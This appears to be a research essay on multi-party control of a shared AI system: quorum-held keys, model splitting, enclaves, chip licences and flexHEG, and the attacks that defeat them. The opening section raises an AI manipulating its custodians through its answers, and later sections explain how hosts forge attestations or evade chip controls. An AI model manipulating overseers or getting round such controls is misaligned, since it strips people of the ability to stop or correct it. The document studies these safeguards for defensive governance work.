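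The forum post *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* proposes using homomorphic encryption to keep an AI under control. The AI would train and run entirely on encrypted data, and secret custodians would each hold a share of the key. A quorum of custodians would have to cooperate to send the AI a question or read an answer. They would use the key inside a program whose workings are hidden by "indistinguishability obfuscation", so that nobody saw the whole key. If the AI behaved badly, the custodians would destroy enough shares to make a quorum impossible, which means two shares if the quorum is four out of five. The AI could then no longer understand or influence the world, because its inputs and outputs would be unreadable.

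The author admits that the scheme would need an extremely large amount of computation and that passing every question and answer through a quorum would be a bottleneck. Critics replied that a server-room switch with keys held by several people would achieve nearly the same result. They also argued that people are the most vulnerable part of the scheme, because the custodians must read the decrypted answers to notice bad behaviour, and the AI could manipulate them through those answers. The author agreed but pointed out that thieves gain nothing from stealing encrypted weights. This is an advantage for the five principals, because a switch in A's server room would not stop A from copying the weights before anyone used it.

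### Dividing the model into pieces

In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) looked for a method that needs less computation. They put the extra computation at more than 24 times for multi-party computation and more than 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption, and ruled out both for training large networks. Their alternative, developed at DeepMind, gives each party some of the model's weights in readable form.

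In one example, Alice holds the first layer of a network and Bob holds the rest. Alice passes the input through her layer and sends the resulting numbers to Bob, who completes the calculation. During training, Bob also compares the output with the correct answer, adjusts his layers and sends Alice the information she needs to adjust hers. Either can stop the model by refusing to take part. Nothing needs encrypting, so the model runs at close to its normal speed, apart from the time spent sending messages.

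How well this protects the model depends on how easily Bob could replace Alice's layer. Martic and colleagues call this the model completion problem. They assume that the attacker has all the training data and every weight except the missing ones, and they measure

hardness = cost of retraining to a given performance ÷ original cost of reaching it,

using the cheapest retraining method available. A hardness of 0 means that the missing piece offers no protection. A hardness of 1 means that the attacker might as well start from scratch.

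Researchers tested two image classifiers and three kinds of game-playing agent. After training each model, they reset a layer or block to random values and retrained it using up to four methods. Full recovery took about 40% of the original amount of training for both image classifiers. Partial recovery often took much less, especially for ResNet50, whose "skip connections" carry information past some of its layers. Modern language models also have skip connections, so they too may be easy to repair most of the way, but the experiments did not test any language models.

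The game-playing agents were harder to complete, because an agent with a damaged network plays badly and so no longer produces the experience it needs to learn from. Retraining one of the agents became much easier when the researchers supplied recordings of the intact agent's play. The principals would therefore have to guard the training records as well as the weights. Making the missing piece bigger gave little extra protection. Two versions of one classifier were equally easy to complete, although one had about ten times as many weights as the other.

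The 40% figure is an upper limit. Martic and colleagues tried only a few methods and expected much faster ones to exist. An attacker might also have recorded the numbers that Alice sent while the model was running, which would show exactly what her layer does to each input.

A missing piece of a model is therefore much weaker protection than a missing share of a key. Three key holders with a quota of four cannot work towards the fourth share, because a guess that is off by one is as useless as any other wrong guess. Three principals with most of a model can fill the gap with random numbers and improve them by training, because they can measure after each step whether the model has got better. They can also stop early if a slightly worse model is good enough. Withholding part of a model protects it less whenever chips or training methods improve, whereas Shamir's guarantee does not depend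 on computing power.

The four-vote rule makes this worse. If each of the five principals holds a different fifth of the model, all five must take part, so any one of them can stop it from running. To let any four run it, the principals could cut the model into ten pieces and give each piece to a different pair, with both members holding a copy, as in Ito, Saito and Nishizeki's method for sharing keys. Any three principals would then hold nine of the ten pieces between them and would have to retrain only the missing one.

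Pluralis Research works on "protocol models", which spread a network over many participants so that none of them ever holds all its weights. Participants in such a network can make stolen pieces go out of date by changing their pieces in ways that cancel out. Suppose one piece multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies the result by 5. If their holders change these numbers to 12 and 2.5, the model still multiplies by 30, but a thief who combines the old first piece with the new second one gets 15. Real networks would use large tables of numbers instead of single multipliers. Like refreshing the shares of a key, this hinders a thief who collects pieces slowly, but not participants who pool their current pieces. A thief can also try to repair a mismatch by retraining.

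Cheng, Contente and colleagues propose in *OML* ("open, monetizable and loyal") to publish a model in a form that anyone can run but that works well only on inputs its owner has approved. Cheng's 2025 lecture slides, also titled *OML*, describe the idea as keeping a very small "critical compute" under control while users do most of the work themselves. He suggests that several parties could perform the critical part by multi-party computation, which would be practical if that part were small enough. In one version, the critical part is a digital signature on each input, so the five principals could require a threshold signature from four of them.

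It is hard to attach the check to the model, because a user who has the whole file can find a simple signature check and delete it. Cheng considers disguising the software, which only makes the check harder to delete, and encrypting the weights homomorphically, which he estimates takes around 1,000 times the normal computation. He also notes that perfect protection is impossible if an attacker can obtain unlimited approved answers, because the attacker could eventually reconstruct the model from the answers alone. Owners would therefore have to limit how many answers they approve.

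OML 1.0, the system that exists, tries to detect unapproved use but does not block it. Its developers train the model to give secret answers to secret questions, and inspectors put these questions to public AI services to find out who is running the model without reporting it. Cheng reports hiding 24,576 of these question-and-answer pairs in a model with eight billion weights without making it noticeably worse. Whoever hosts the model also pays a deposit, which they can lose. OML 1.0 might deter a company that sells access to the model, but it would do little against A, which could run its copy privately and would gladly give up a deposit for a powerful AI.

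### Releasing the key to an enclave

A secure enclave hides the weights from the machine's own operator, but they are readable inside it, so the processor can multiply them in the usual way. Remote attestation, a signed statement by the chip about which software it is running, tells the key holders where they are sending the key. With a quota of four, the procedure could work like this:

1. Four principals approve the fingerprint of the program that will run the model, including its filters and its rules about who may use it.
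2. A starts the program in an enclave. The program creates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one inside.
3. The chip signs a statement containing the program's fingerprint, its public key and a random number that the key holders have just sent, which shows that the statement is new.
4. Each key holder's device checks the chip's signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved one.
5. If both are correct, the device encrypts its partial decryption with the program's public key. The program combines four of these, recovers the file key and decrypts the weights inside the enclave.

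In the toy example, A, B, C and D would encrypt and send 171, 365, 157 and 327. The last division, which previously exposed the file key to the host, now happens where A cannot see it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a working prototype of part of this. The institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, built it with the start-up Mithril Security. A model's owner, called the custodian, leases the model to a borrower, who runs it inside an Intel enclave on the borrower's own machines. The borrower cannot read the weights, and the custodian gets reliable reports of how much computing the borrower does and an off-switch that the borrower cannot remove. The prototype has one custodian and no quorum. It was not ready for practical use because it ran on CPUs rather than GPUs and needed protection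 against some known hardware attacks.

Speed is much less of a problem now. Cheng's slides rejected enclaves for large models on the grounds that no GPU with one was on sale, but Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured one, Nvidia's H100, in *Confidential LLM Inference*. It handled 4% to 8% less work in its protected mode, and the loss shrank when it processed longer inputs or more requests at once. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the newer H200 with a model of eight billion weights. The overhead was high for short inputs and few requests but fell as the GPU had more to calculate. Where such GPUs are not available, *SecureInfer* (2025) divides the work between an enclave in the main processor and an ordinary GPU, which takes about twice as long as using the GPU alone. This is still more than a thousand times faster than computing on shares, since *SecureInfer* reports 8.44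 tokens a second and PUMA takes three minutes for one, although the models and machines differ.

With enclaves, the principals also don't have to choose between collecting four approvals after every power cut and trusting A with the key. Attestation allows A to restart the approved program without being able to read the weights. The key holders' devices could therefore respond to restart requests automatically, as long as the program's fingerprint is still on the approved list.

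B and C also regain the ability to change their minds. The four principals can write the program so that it erases the weights unless it periodically receives four new signatures, and A cannot remove this rule without changing the fingerprint. The program could count tokens and send the key holders a new random number to sign after every million. It must not rely on A's clock, which A could stop.

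The weights stay secret only if the approved program is sound. A fault that lets a user print out parts of the memory could leak them, even though the quorum approved the program. The principals' own experts would have to inspect the program and build it from the source code themselves, to confirm that the fingerprint belongs to the version they inspected. The principals also have to trust the chip maker, because anyone who can sign false attestations can obtain the key for a program that copies the weights. A can also attack the chips physically, because they are in its own building.

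### Permission to run and permission for one use

Four signatures on "run version 7" authorize running the model, but they do not determine whether someone may then use it to draft a budget or to look for weaknesses in another principal's military networks. Permission for a particular use covers a single request or a narrow class of requests. The principals' ability to enforce it depends partly on what the host and the key holders can see.

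| Design | What goes in | What the host sees | Speed | Who can obtain the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing on shares | Shares of the weights and the prompt | Random-looking numbers | Minutes per token for seven billion weights | Enough machine operators: any two of three in PUMA |
| Encrypted weights | Weights encrypted under a split key | Encrypted numbers | Slower than the estimated 1.61 minutes per token with readable weights | Four key holders, or a host that tricks them into decrypting the weights |
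| Divided model | A readable piece for each principal | Its own piece and the numbers passing through | Close to normal | Anyone who can retrain the missing piece |
| Enclave | Encrypted weights and, after approval, their key | Encrypted data | 4% to 8% less work on an H100 | Four key holders, the chip maker, or anyone who breaks the chip |

When several machines compute on shares, their operators take part in generating every token and can stop at any time. They can therefore limit how much each customer uses the model, but they can't tell what she uses it for because they see only random-looking numbers. They could also run a filter on shares, which would add to an already enormous overhead.

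With encrypted weights, four key holders must help make each answer readable. In the kill-switch proposal, they read the answer first, so they can refuse to release a dangerous one, but the customer loses her privacy. Kanpak and colleagues have them convert the answer so that only the customer can read it, which means they approve something they have not seen. In a divided model, the holder of the first piece usually sees the prompt and the holder of the last sees the answer, while the principals in between see long lists of numbers that are difficult to interpret. OML's signature on each input would give permission for a single use, if somebody could attach it securely.

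An enclave can do this with existing technology. The approved program can read the prompt and the answer without showing them to A, and apply the agreed filters. For the most sensitive work, it can require four signatures on the exact request. A program that contains no training code cannot fine-tune the model, even if a director describes the fine-tuning as maintenance.

The program still has to recognise sensitive requests. A user can divide a forbidden project into hundreds of questions that each look harmless, and a filter that examines one question at a time will miss the pattern. To detect it, the program would have to keep records of each user's requests, and the principals would have to agree on who may read them.

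## Chips that need a quorum's signatures to keep running

An enclave can make one program wait for four signatures, but it doesn't control what else A does with its machines. A could stop the approved program and use the same chips to train a new model that the other principals have never seen. To prevent that, the signature check has to cover everything a chip computes. Several proposals call for building the check into AI chips or attaching it to them, so that a chip stops working unless enough principals keep signing.

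### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is the broadest of these proposals. The researcher David Dalrymple came up with the concept, and the British research agency ARIA commissioned a three-part study of it, dated April 2025. The study's overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes two additions to an AI chip.

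One is a guarantee processor, a small general-purpose computer that sits between the AI chip and the rest of the world. It can read the data and instructions going in and out, encrypt whatever leaves, and block work that breaks the agreed rules. The other is a tamper-resistant enclosure around both chips and their memory. If someone tries to open it, a separate circuit erases the secret keys inside and can also permanently ruin the AI chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses. How well an enclosure would hold up in A's own building is a separate problem.

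A rule might cap the amount of computing that goes into any one model, but this is difficult because a training run spreads over thousands of chips. In *Part II* of their study, Petrie and Aarne (2025) have each guarantee processor keep a log with a separate count for every chip whose work contributed to its data. The log travels with the data, and the receiving processor keeps the higher count for each chip. Suppose chip 1 does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip 2, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, chip 1's processor would add the incoming 3,000 to the 2,000 it had already counted and get 5,000. Separate counts give the correct total of 3,000.

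A could try to get around the cap by saving a half-trained model and feeding it into a "new" run as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne would therefore require either an auditor's statement about where outside data came from or a long delay before chips can use it. With a cap of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, a run of 10²⁷ operations would need ten stages separated by nine delays, adding 27 months of waiting.

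The processor can enforce only rules about things it can measure. It can count operations, but it cannot detect who will benefit from the work or how the answer will be used. A developer might also build a large system from several smaller models, each below the cap. When a decision can't be reduced to a measurement, the processor can instead require signatures from people who have reviewed the case.

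The principals also need to trust the guarantee processor, since A might hide a weakness in one it designed. Petrie and Aarne want its design to be open source. Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest in *Part III* that rival blocs could each build a processor and pass everything through both. The device would lock if their outputs differed, so a hidden weakness in one processor would not be enough to compromise the device. Using two processors might raise the overhead from about 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

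### Counting to four on the chip

The rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware, the low-level program that runs the device. Anyone who can replace the firmware can change the rules, so the processor should accept an update only when k of n named parties have signed it. Petrie and Aarne give this check as Algorithm 1, which takes the new firmware, a list of signatures with the signers' names, the authorised signers' public keys, and the quota k.

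1. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the new firmware and starts an empty list of valid signers.
2. It takes a signature and looks up the signer's name. If the name is not authorised, or is already on the list of valid signers, it skips the signature.
3. It checks the signature against the fingerprint, using that signer's public key. If the signature is valid, it adds the name to the list.
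4. When the list contains k names, it accepts the update. If the signatures run out before that, it rejects the update.

Suppose the quota is four and the processor receives signatures from A, B, B again, F (an outsider), C, D and E. It skips B's second signature and F's. It rejects C's because C signed an earlier version. The signatures from A, B, D and E meet the quota, so the processor accepts the update. A forger can't use up C's vote by sending a false signature in C's name, because the processor marks a member as having signed only if the signature is valid.

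Algorithm 1 would also accept last year's firmware, with its looser rules, because four principals once signed it. Some chips defend against this with rollback protection, storing a version number and refusing firmware with a lower one. But this only stops A from going back after an update, and A may never install the update.

Different changes can have different quotas. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a setting within a fixed range. The five principals might require four signatures for new firmware but only three to move the computing cap between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. The quota itself must not be one of the adjustable settings, or A, B and C could lower it from four to three and then install any firmware they liked.

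In the February 2025 talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) said the mechanism should have "a quorum to change the quorum". He wanted a system that could begin under one country or a few and become more multilateral later without new chips. Under such a rule, four of the five principals could admit a sixth, F, by signing an update that adds F's public key. Starting under one country is riskier. If only A can sign at first, the others depend on A to sign an update that shares control, and any chips A leaves out of that update remain under A's control.

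### Licences that expire

The principals can use an operating licence to make A install new rules. The licence is a signed permission that expires, and a chip without a current one stops or slows down. It has to expire because, as Petrie and colleagues point out, the owner of a chip controls what information reaches it. A could therefore block a message telling the chip to stop, but could not forge a new licence if the others declined to sign one.

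In Petrie and Aarne's version, each licence also states a minimum firmware version. The guarantee processor stops the chip if it has run too long without a new licence, or if its firmware is older than the licence allows. Suppose A's chips run version 12 under a licence that expires at the end of March. In January, four principals sign version 13, which bans a dangerous kind of training. A can ignore it and keep running under the old rules until the licence expires. But the April licence requires version 13 or later, so A has to install the new rules or lose the use of the chips.

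Shorter licences would reduce this delay but give the operators more work. Chips on short licences don't need an internet connection, since staff can deliver a licence by any route, including a one-way link that lets data in but not out. Dalrymple wants rule changes to be possible perhaps every ten minutes, so that governments can respond to an AI emergency. Principals who renewed licences that often would have to automate the routine signatures and reserve human votes for rule changes.

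The processor also needs a clock that A cannot stop. If the processor counts working cycles instead, A can save up licensed time by leaving chips idle. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of licensing that could have the same weakness. Each licence grants a budget of operations, and the chip stops or slows severely once it has used them. Giving each licence an expiry date as well as a budget would limit hoarding.

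A single guarantee processor gives an attacker a single target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would instead scatter thousands of tiny "security blocks" across the chip. Each block controls some small but necessary operation, such as an addition or the routing of data. It works like this:

1. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero, so the operations it controls do not run.
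2. Each block generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that particular number. Because the number is new each time, an old licence is useless.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance. Each operation then uses up one unit, and the block stops when none are left.

Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100. To run the chip without the required signatures, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks while leaving the circuits they control intact. The design does much less than a guarantee processor, since it cannot inspect the chip's work or apply a rule to it.

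Petrie leaves open who should authorise the chips, but recommends a quorum to protect against the theft of signing keys. A threshold signature seems better than a multi-signature for this design because the manufacturer would build the public key permanently into the circuit. With a multi-signature, this would also fix the list of principals, whereas the principals could still admit F by resharing a threshold key. However, they could never retire that key, so a former quorum that kept its old shares could go on issuing licences for as long as the chips lasted.

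People could not approve these licences one by one. Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks on each chip, a million chips and two licences per block each day, which comes to two billion licences a day. Each principal would need its own signing machine to follow a standing instruction such as "renew these chips until 1 March". The key holders would vote on the instruction.

### Needing four to permit or four to forbid

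"Four of the five must agree" can mean that four must agree to let the chips run or that four must agree to stop them, and these rules give power to different principals. The only reliable way to stop a chip is to withhold its licence, so the number of signatures a licence needs determines both how many principals must agree to run the chips and how many must agree to stop them.

| Signatures needed for a licence | Who can keep the chips running | Who can stop them |
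|---|---|---|
| Five | All five principals together | Any one |
| Four | Any four | Any two |
| Three | Any three | Any three |
| Two | Any two | Any four |
| One | Any one | All five together |

If the five principals want a shutdown to require a supermajority of four, they should make the chips accept licences with only two signatures. When four principals refuse to sign, the one remaining signature is not enough.

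Petrie and colleagues mention requiring licences from any one, a majority or all of a group of governments. Aarne and Petrie see an advantage in accepting a licence from any one of several major states, since anyone's chips could then be disabled only if all of those states refused to license them. This would reassure a state that fears a hostile coalition could shut down its chips. But the rule would be useless against A, which could sign its own licences forever, and even with a quota of two, A would need only one ally.

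Requiring four signatures protects the other principals from A but lets any two of them shut down everything, including services that nobody objects to. They could threaten to do so at every renewal. The five principals can avoid this problem with separate licences. A licence with three signatures could keep the chips running models that the principals have already approved, in line with the charter's rule for ordinary decisions, while each new training run would need its own licence with four. Petrie and colleagues allow for licences that name one specific run. The guarantee processor would then have to detect training from the computations themselves, regardless of how A's staff labelled it.

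### Who approves new rules

In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, a small group of major states or blocs act as "approvers", and all of them, rather than four out of five, must sign every new set of rules. The rules last for a limited time, for example three months, after which the chips lock unless their owners install a new version. If the approvers can't all agree on new rules, a majority of them can extend the current ones.

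Requiring unanimity makes it difficult for one group to use the chips for its own political ends. But because every approver must sign, the one most willing to take risks limits how strict the rules can be. Adding approvers worsens this problem and slows negotiations. Smaller states might refuse to join a system in which they have no say, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that they could act together as one approver.

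With a k-of-n vote, no single state can block a necessary rule. But a supermajority could also throttle a type of chip that mainly one state uses, or pressure a leading AI developer into sharing its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on vetoes for this reason. They also give a counterargument, that a supermajority might need power over a single state to stop it from becoming too dominant. States that don't know which of them will take the lead might accept the risk of having that power used against them.

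Aarne and Petrie write that a state needs n−k votes for a veto, but blocking takes n−k+1. For the five principals, where k is four, n−k is one, yet a single objector can't stop the other four. A state that relied on the lower figure in treaty negotiations would not get the veto it had bargained for.

### When talks fail

Expiring rules put pressure on everyone to reach an agreement, especially those who depend most on their chips. Aarne and Petrie consider an approver that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips. It could refuse to sign the next version of the rules, which would shut down everyone else's chips while its own kept running. To prevent this, a majority can extend the current version, for example by keeping version 12 in force if talks on version 13 collapse in March.

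That power creates a new way to cheat. Suppose new rules need four signatures and an extension needs three. A, B, C and D publicly sign version 13 of the rules, but A, B and C then secretly sign an extension of version 12 for a data centre the others don't know about. The chips there can't detect that version 13 exists, so they keep running under the old rules.

The two quotas determine how many principals would have to cheat by signing both documents. A new version needs four of the five signatures and an extension needs three, so at least two principals must sign both (4 + 3 − 5 = 2). If an extension also needed four signatures, at least three would have to sign both. But then any two principals could refuse to extend the rules in order to extract concessions from the others, which is the problem extensions were meant to solve. If an extension needed only one signature, E could extend version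 12 alone without having signed version 13.

Aarne and Petrie consider two other remedies. Chips could prove remotely which firmware version they run, and rollback protection could stop them from returning to an older one. This works only for chips that inspectors know about, and a government could claim that some of its chips were lost in transit. If each licence is specific to one device, the principals could refuse to license the missing chips, but they would also have to prove to one another that nobody had secretly licensed them.

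The remaining proposal would restrict the signing keys. Each key would sit inside its own guarantee processor, which would number or time-stamp everything it signed and would not sign conflicting versions for the same period. Once B's device had signed version 13 for April to June, it could not extend version 12 into April. If version 13 had a serious bug, the principals could still reissue the old rules openly as version 14. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. Each principal would have to create its key inside the device, because a copy kept elsewhere could sign anything without numbering it.

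### Limits on the rule makers

The holders of the signing keys could abuse their control over everyone else's computing. Dalrymple would therefore require the policies to be public, so that governments have no secret way to shut down a particular data centre. He would also not allow the mechanism to be used to secretly read the owner's data, even after later updates.

A baseline ruleset would go further by defining what a chip may still do after its licence or rules expire. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. It might allow any computation on a small group of chips with a slow outside connection, since such a group could not easily join a large training run. It might also allow particular programs that the authorities have signed as permanently safe. If ordinary services could continue under the baseline, a failed negotiation would do less damage, and states might more readily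 accept a vote without a veto.

For a shared AI, permanent permission is dangerous. Suppose four principals sign "version 7 with safeguards file 12" as permanently safe, and B and C later discover that the model helps people design weapons. They can no longer stop it by refusing to renew a licence. The principals could avoid this by limiting the baseline to small clusters and to programs unrelated to the shared model. They would still have to make the baseline strict enough to preserve the controls and generous enough to be useful to owners from the outset, because they could not force owners to install a correction.

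A ratchet lets rules change in only one direction. In Aarne and Petrie's version, rules can only become more permissive. The principals can achieve this by making updates voluntary, because owners will install updates that give them new freedoms and ignore those that take freedoms away. This protects owners from an abusive majority, but it also prevents the principals from responding to a newly discovered danger or forcing anyone to fix a security flaw.

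A ratchet could still suit a system that begins with very tight rules. After a serious AI accident, for example, governments might ban all large computations on the new chips and then permit specific kinds as they learned which were safe. No permission could be withdrawn, so the five principals would have reason to require at least four signatures for each one.

Dalrymple also wants updates that permanently rule out certain future policies. The principals could use one to promise that nobody will ever restrict, say, weather forecasting. A rule against treating one state unfairly would be much harder to write, because a chip would need a technical test for unfairness. For example, a majority could harm E without mentioning it by restricting a type of model that only E uses.

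### One set of signatures for every machine

In January 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a much simpler proposal in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025). He wanted governments to be able to reduce the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years if AI became dangerous, to give people more time to prepare. Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that let it run only if it received three signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. Consumer devices would be exempt.

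A licence for one of Petrie's security blocks works only in that block, whereas the same signatures would work on every machine, so the three bodies could not authorise one machine without authorising all of them. Buterin gave this as a reason for putting the control into hardware. When a law orders a shutdown, officials can exempt the armed forces and companies close to them, but there would be no practical way to do this with shared signatures.

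The bodies might still try to send the week's signatures privately to a few favoured machines. Buterin suggested that chips could also require cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain. This would stop the bodies from favouring some machines, because any owner could then copy the signatures and use them.

The same feature prevents the scheme from carrying out most of the decisions the five principals want to make. It cannot approve version 7 and reject version 8, allow a model to run but not to train, or turn off only a batch of stolen chips. If A misused its machines, the others could respond only by stopping every machine, including their own. Having to stop their own machines would discourage frivolous shutdowns, but A might also doubt that the others would ever go through with one. Buterin designed the scheme for rare emergencies, and it is better suited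 to them than to running a shared project.

Requiring all three signatures also gives each body a veto over industrial AI worldwide. This fits Buterin's purpose, since he wanted a pause that would be easy to start. He thinks the ability to pause would do little harm to developers until a crisis came. That is true only if none of the three bodies uses its veto to extract concessions, as Aarne and Petrie fear their approvers might.

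Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that a reader thought it naive to expect such a large reduction without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that it would be difficult, but argued that it would be less difficult than other kinds of pause because governments would make the important decisions before the dangerous period began. A country that wanted to defect would then have to manufacture new hardware, which would take months of preparation, and could not just flip a few switches in secret.

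His reply is fairly convincing about defection if nobody can disable the trusted chips already in use, but he doesn't explain why rival governments would agree to install them. In the original post, Buterin acknowledged that the scheme has holes and is only temporary, since in five years a laptop may be able to do what needs a supercomputer today.

### Knowing where a chip is

Proposals for chip controls often include location checks, which test where a chip is rather than whether a quorum has approved its use. A trusted computer, called a landmark, sends the chip a coded challenge and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond proves that the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. In practice, the estimate is usually only precise enough to identify the country.

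*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls location checks the best-developed concept for on-chip controls. It separately lists multi-party control, in which several signers share the power to start a frontier training run. The difference matters to the five principals because A's machines would pass every location check while they stayed in A's own building. A check could reveal that A had moved chips to a secret site in another country, but it could not show whether four principals had approved the work.

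If a chip stops working when no landmark confirms its location, whoever runs the landmarks can disable it by not replying. Petrie and colleagues suggest hiding the chip's identity from the landmark and letting the chip accept replies from landmarks in several states. If a reply from any one landmark is enough, a landmark run by A would keep A's chips running, just as A's signature would if licences needed only one.

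### From design to working chips

In April 2025, flexHEG was still a research plan. Petrie and Aarne thought an outside team with $10 million to $100 million could develop a version that worked with leading AI chips. The existing parts were limited and included a prototype that measured a chip's power use from outside and a demonstration of testing a model without revealing either the model or the tests. The Future of Life Institute's enclave prototype had an off-switch but no quorum.

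Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for a major wave of data-centre construction. Their estimates suggest that new chips alone could not meet that date. They estimated that manufacturers would need one to four years to change all the leading designs, and that the older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become obsolete for frontier work. If manufacturers started in April 2025, the older chips would become obsolete between the end of 2028 and early 2033.

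One proposal for saving time was to modify replaceable parts, especially the network card that connects a chip to others. New firmware would be faster still. Some chips already reject firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, so the manufacturer could issue a version that requires regular licences. This would give the manufacturer great power, because it could also sign a version without that requirement. To prevent this, the chip would have to require four signatures from the principals, as well as the manufacturer's, before accepting any new firmware.

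In June 2025, Al Ramiah and colleagues likewise said that not all of their proposed mechanisms were ready for use, particularly those that involve changes to hardware. According to Buterin, governments were seriously considering hardware regulation by the start of that year, but generally as export control. Such rules restrict the chips that a country sells to others, so if A is the exporter, they don't cover A's own machines.

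Even a well-designed licence can be defeated if the security of the chip that checks it can be broken. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concluded that the relevant security features of current and next-generation AI chips were unlikely to be robust. It found that most manufacturers of high-performance chips did not appear to have leading outside experts test their security by trying to break it, and that competition favoured speed over security. Fixing a flaw found after installation could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

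## Control of the hardware

A party that controls the machines may be able to use the AI without any votes, even if the rules require a supermajority. This applies to the operator of the data centre, the state where it is located, the company that made the chips, and anyone who has both a copy of the weights and chips that no quorum controls.

### The operator of the data centre

In the enclave procedure, four key holders release the key to the weights after checking the chip's attestation. The weights are safe from A only if A cannot forge the attestation. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that broke this kind of protection on servers they had physical access to.

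| Attack | Products affected | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Protected data, including Intel attestation keys |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | Protected data, including attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and, through stolen keys, Nvidia's protected GPU mode | Cryptographic keys, including attestation keys from some fully updated machines |

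Researchers had previously put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says their equipment cost less than 50 euros. The equipment for TEE.fail costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). KU Leuven also says that Battering RAM leaves no trace and that an attacker could reach a server through maintenance staff or government surveillance. A employs the maintenance staff and, if it is a state, may also run the surveillance.

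TEE.fail matters most to the five principals because it affects the chips that run large models. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker with stolen attestation keys can run AI workloads without the protections that Nvidia's system is supposed to guarantee. With those keys, A could pass off an ordinary machine as an enclave running the approved program, and four honest key holders would send it what it needs to decrypt the weights.

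A thief needs only one attestation key to forge attestations. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, explains that each Intel SGX platform has its own key, so a theft compromises only that processor's identity. But someone checking an attestation can't tell whether a thief signed it, so one theft casts doubt on every attestation.

The chip makers do not regard these attacks as failures of their products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) responds to TEE.fail by saying that physical attacks are out of scope and that AMD plans no mitigations. *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer about an attack by the KU Leuven team and others. Intel also considers WireTap and Battering RAM out of scope, although some of its newer processors have an integrity mode that helps against attacks like Battering RAM. The scope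 of protection is partly a business decision. In December 2025 AMD released mitigations for a different physical attack, even though *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* still describes that attack as outside AMD's threat model.

An ordinary cloud customer can perhaps accept that boundary, because a cloud provider has little reason to attack its customers' servers with special equipment. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that guarded data centres resist physical attacks better, and proposes that organisations vouch for particular machines, since a real fix requires new processor hardware. Intel advises anyone relying on an attestation to consider who physically protects the machine. In the five principals' case, A protects it, so following this advice means trusting the party they wanted to control.

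Some newer attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware reports on Fabricked, a 2026 attack that would let a malicious cloud host read protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestations. It exploits the host's control of firmware that AMD treats as untrusted, so AMD can't dismiss it as out of scope in the same way. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reports extracting a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using only software, which lets an attacker forge attestations for any firmware version.

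Nvidia's Blackwell generation of GPUs extends the protection to groups of connected chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) says the weights are protected in GPU memory and on the links between chips. But the host still manages the network that joins the GPUs, and *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) points out that a customer cannot yet get an attestation of the software and routing tables that control that network. The key holders would therefore be approving a system with one part that A runs and they can't check.

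### Enclosures, inspections and rival designs

The flexHEG proposal, which adds a guarantee processor to each AI chip, addresses physical attacks. Petrie and Aarne distinguish two kinds of enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that somebody has opened it, which deters a host that wants to cheat in secret. A tamper-responding enclosure disables the chip before an intruder can extract its keys or remove the controls. The principals need the second kind if A might be willing to break the rules openly, because evidence of tampering wouldn't deter A from seizing the AI.

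Aarne and Petrie do not expect the first enclosures to withstand an attacker with unrestricted access, so they would add random inspections. Tamper-resistant cameras could watch the machines between visits, and each device could log when it was switched off, so that A would have to explain the gaps. Failed devices would go to a trusted facility for destruction, because otherwise A could report a chip as broken and have unlimited time to take it apart.

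They also suggest extensively testing one in every thousand finished devices. If an attacker slips 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the attacker slips in only one, the chance is 0.1%. Aarne and Petrie note that secretly training a frontier model would take many compromised chips, but extracting a finished model may take only one. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against forbidden training but a poor one against theft. To protect the weights, the principals would have to inspect every machine that receives the key, which is realistic only if they keep the number of those machines small.

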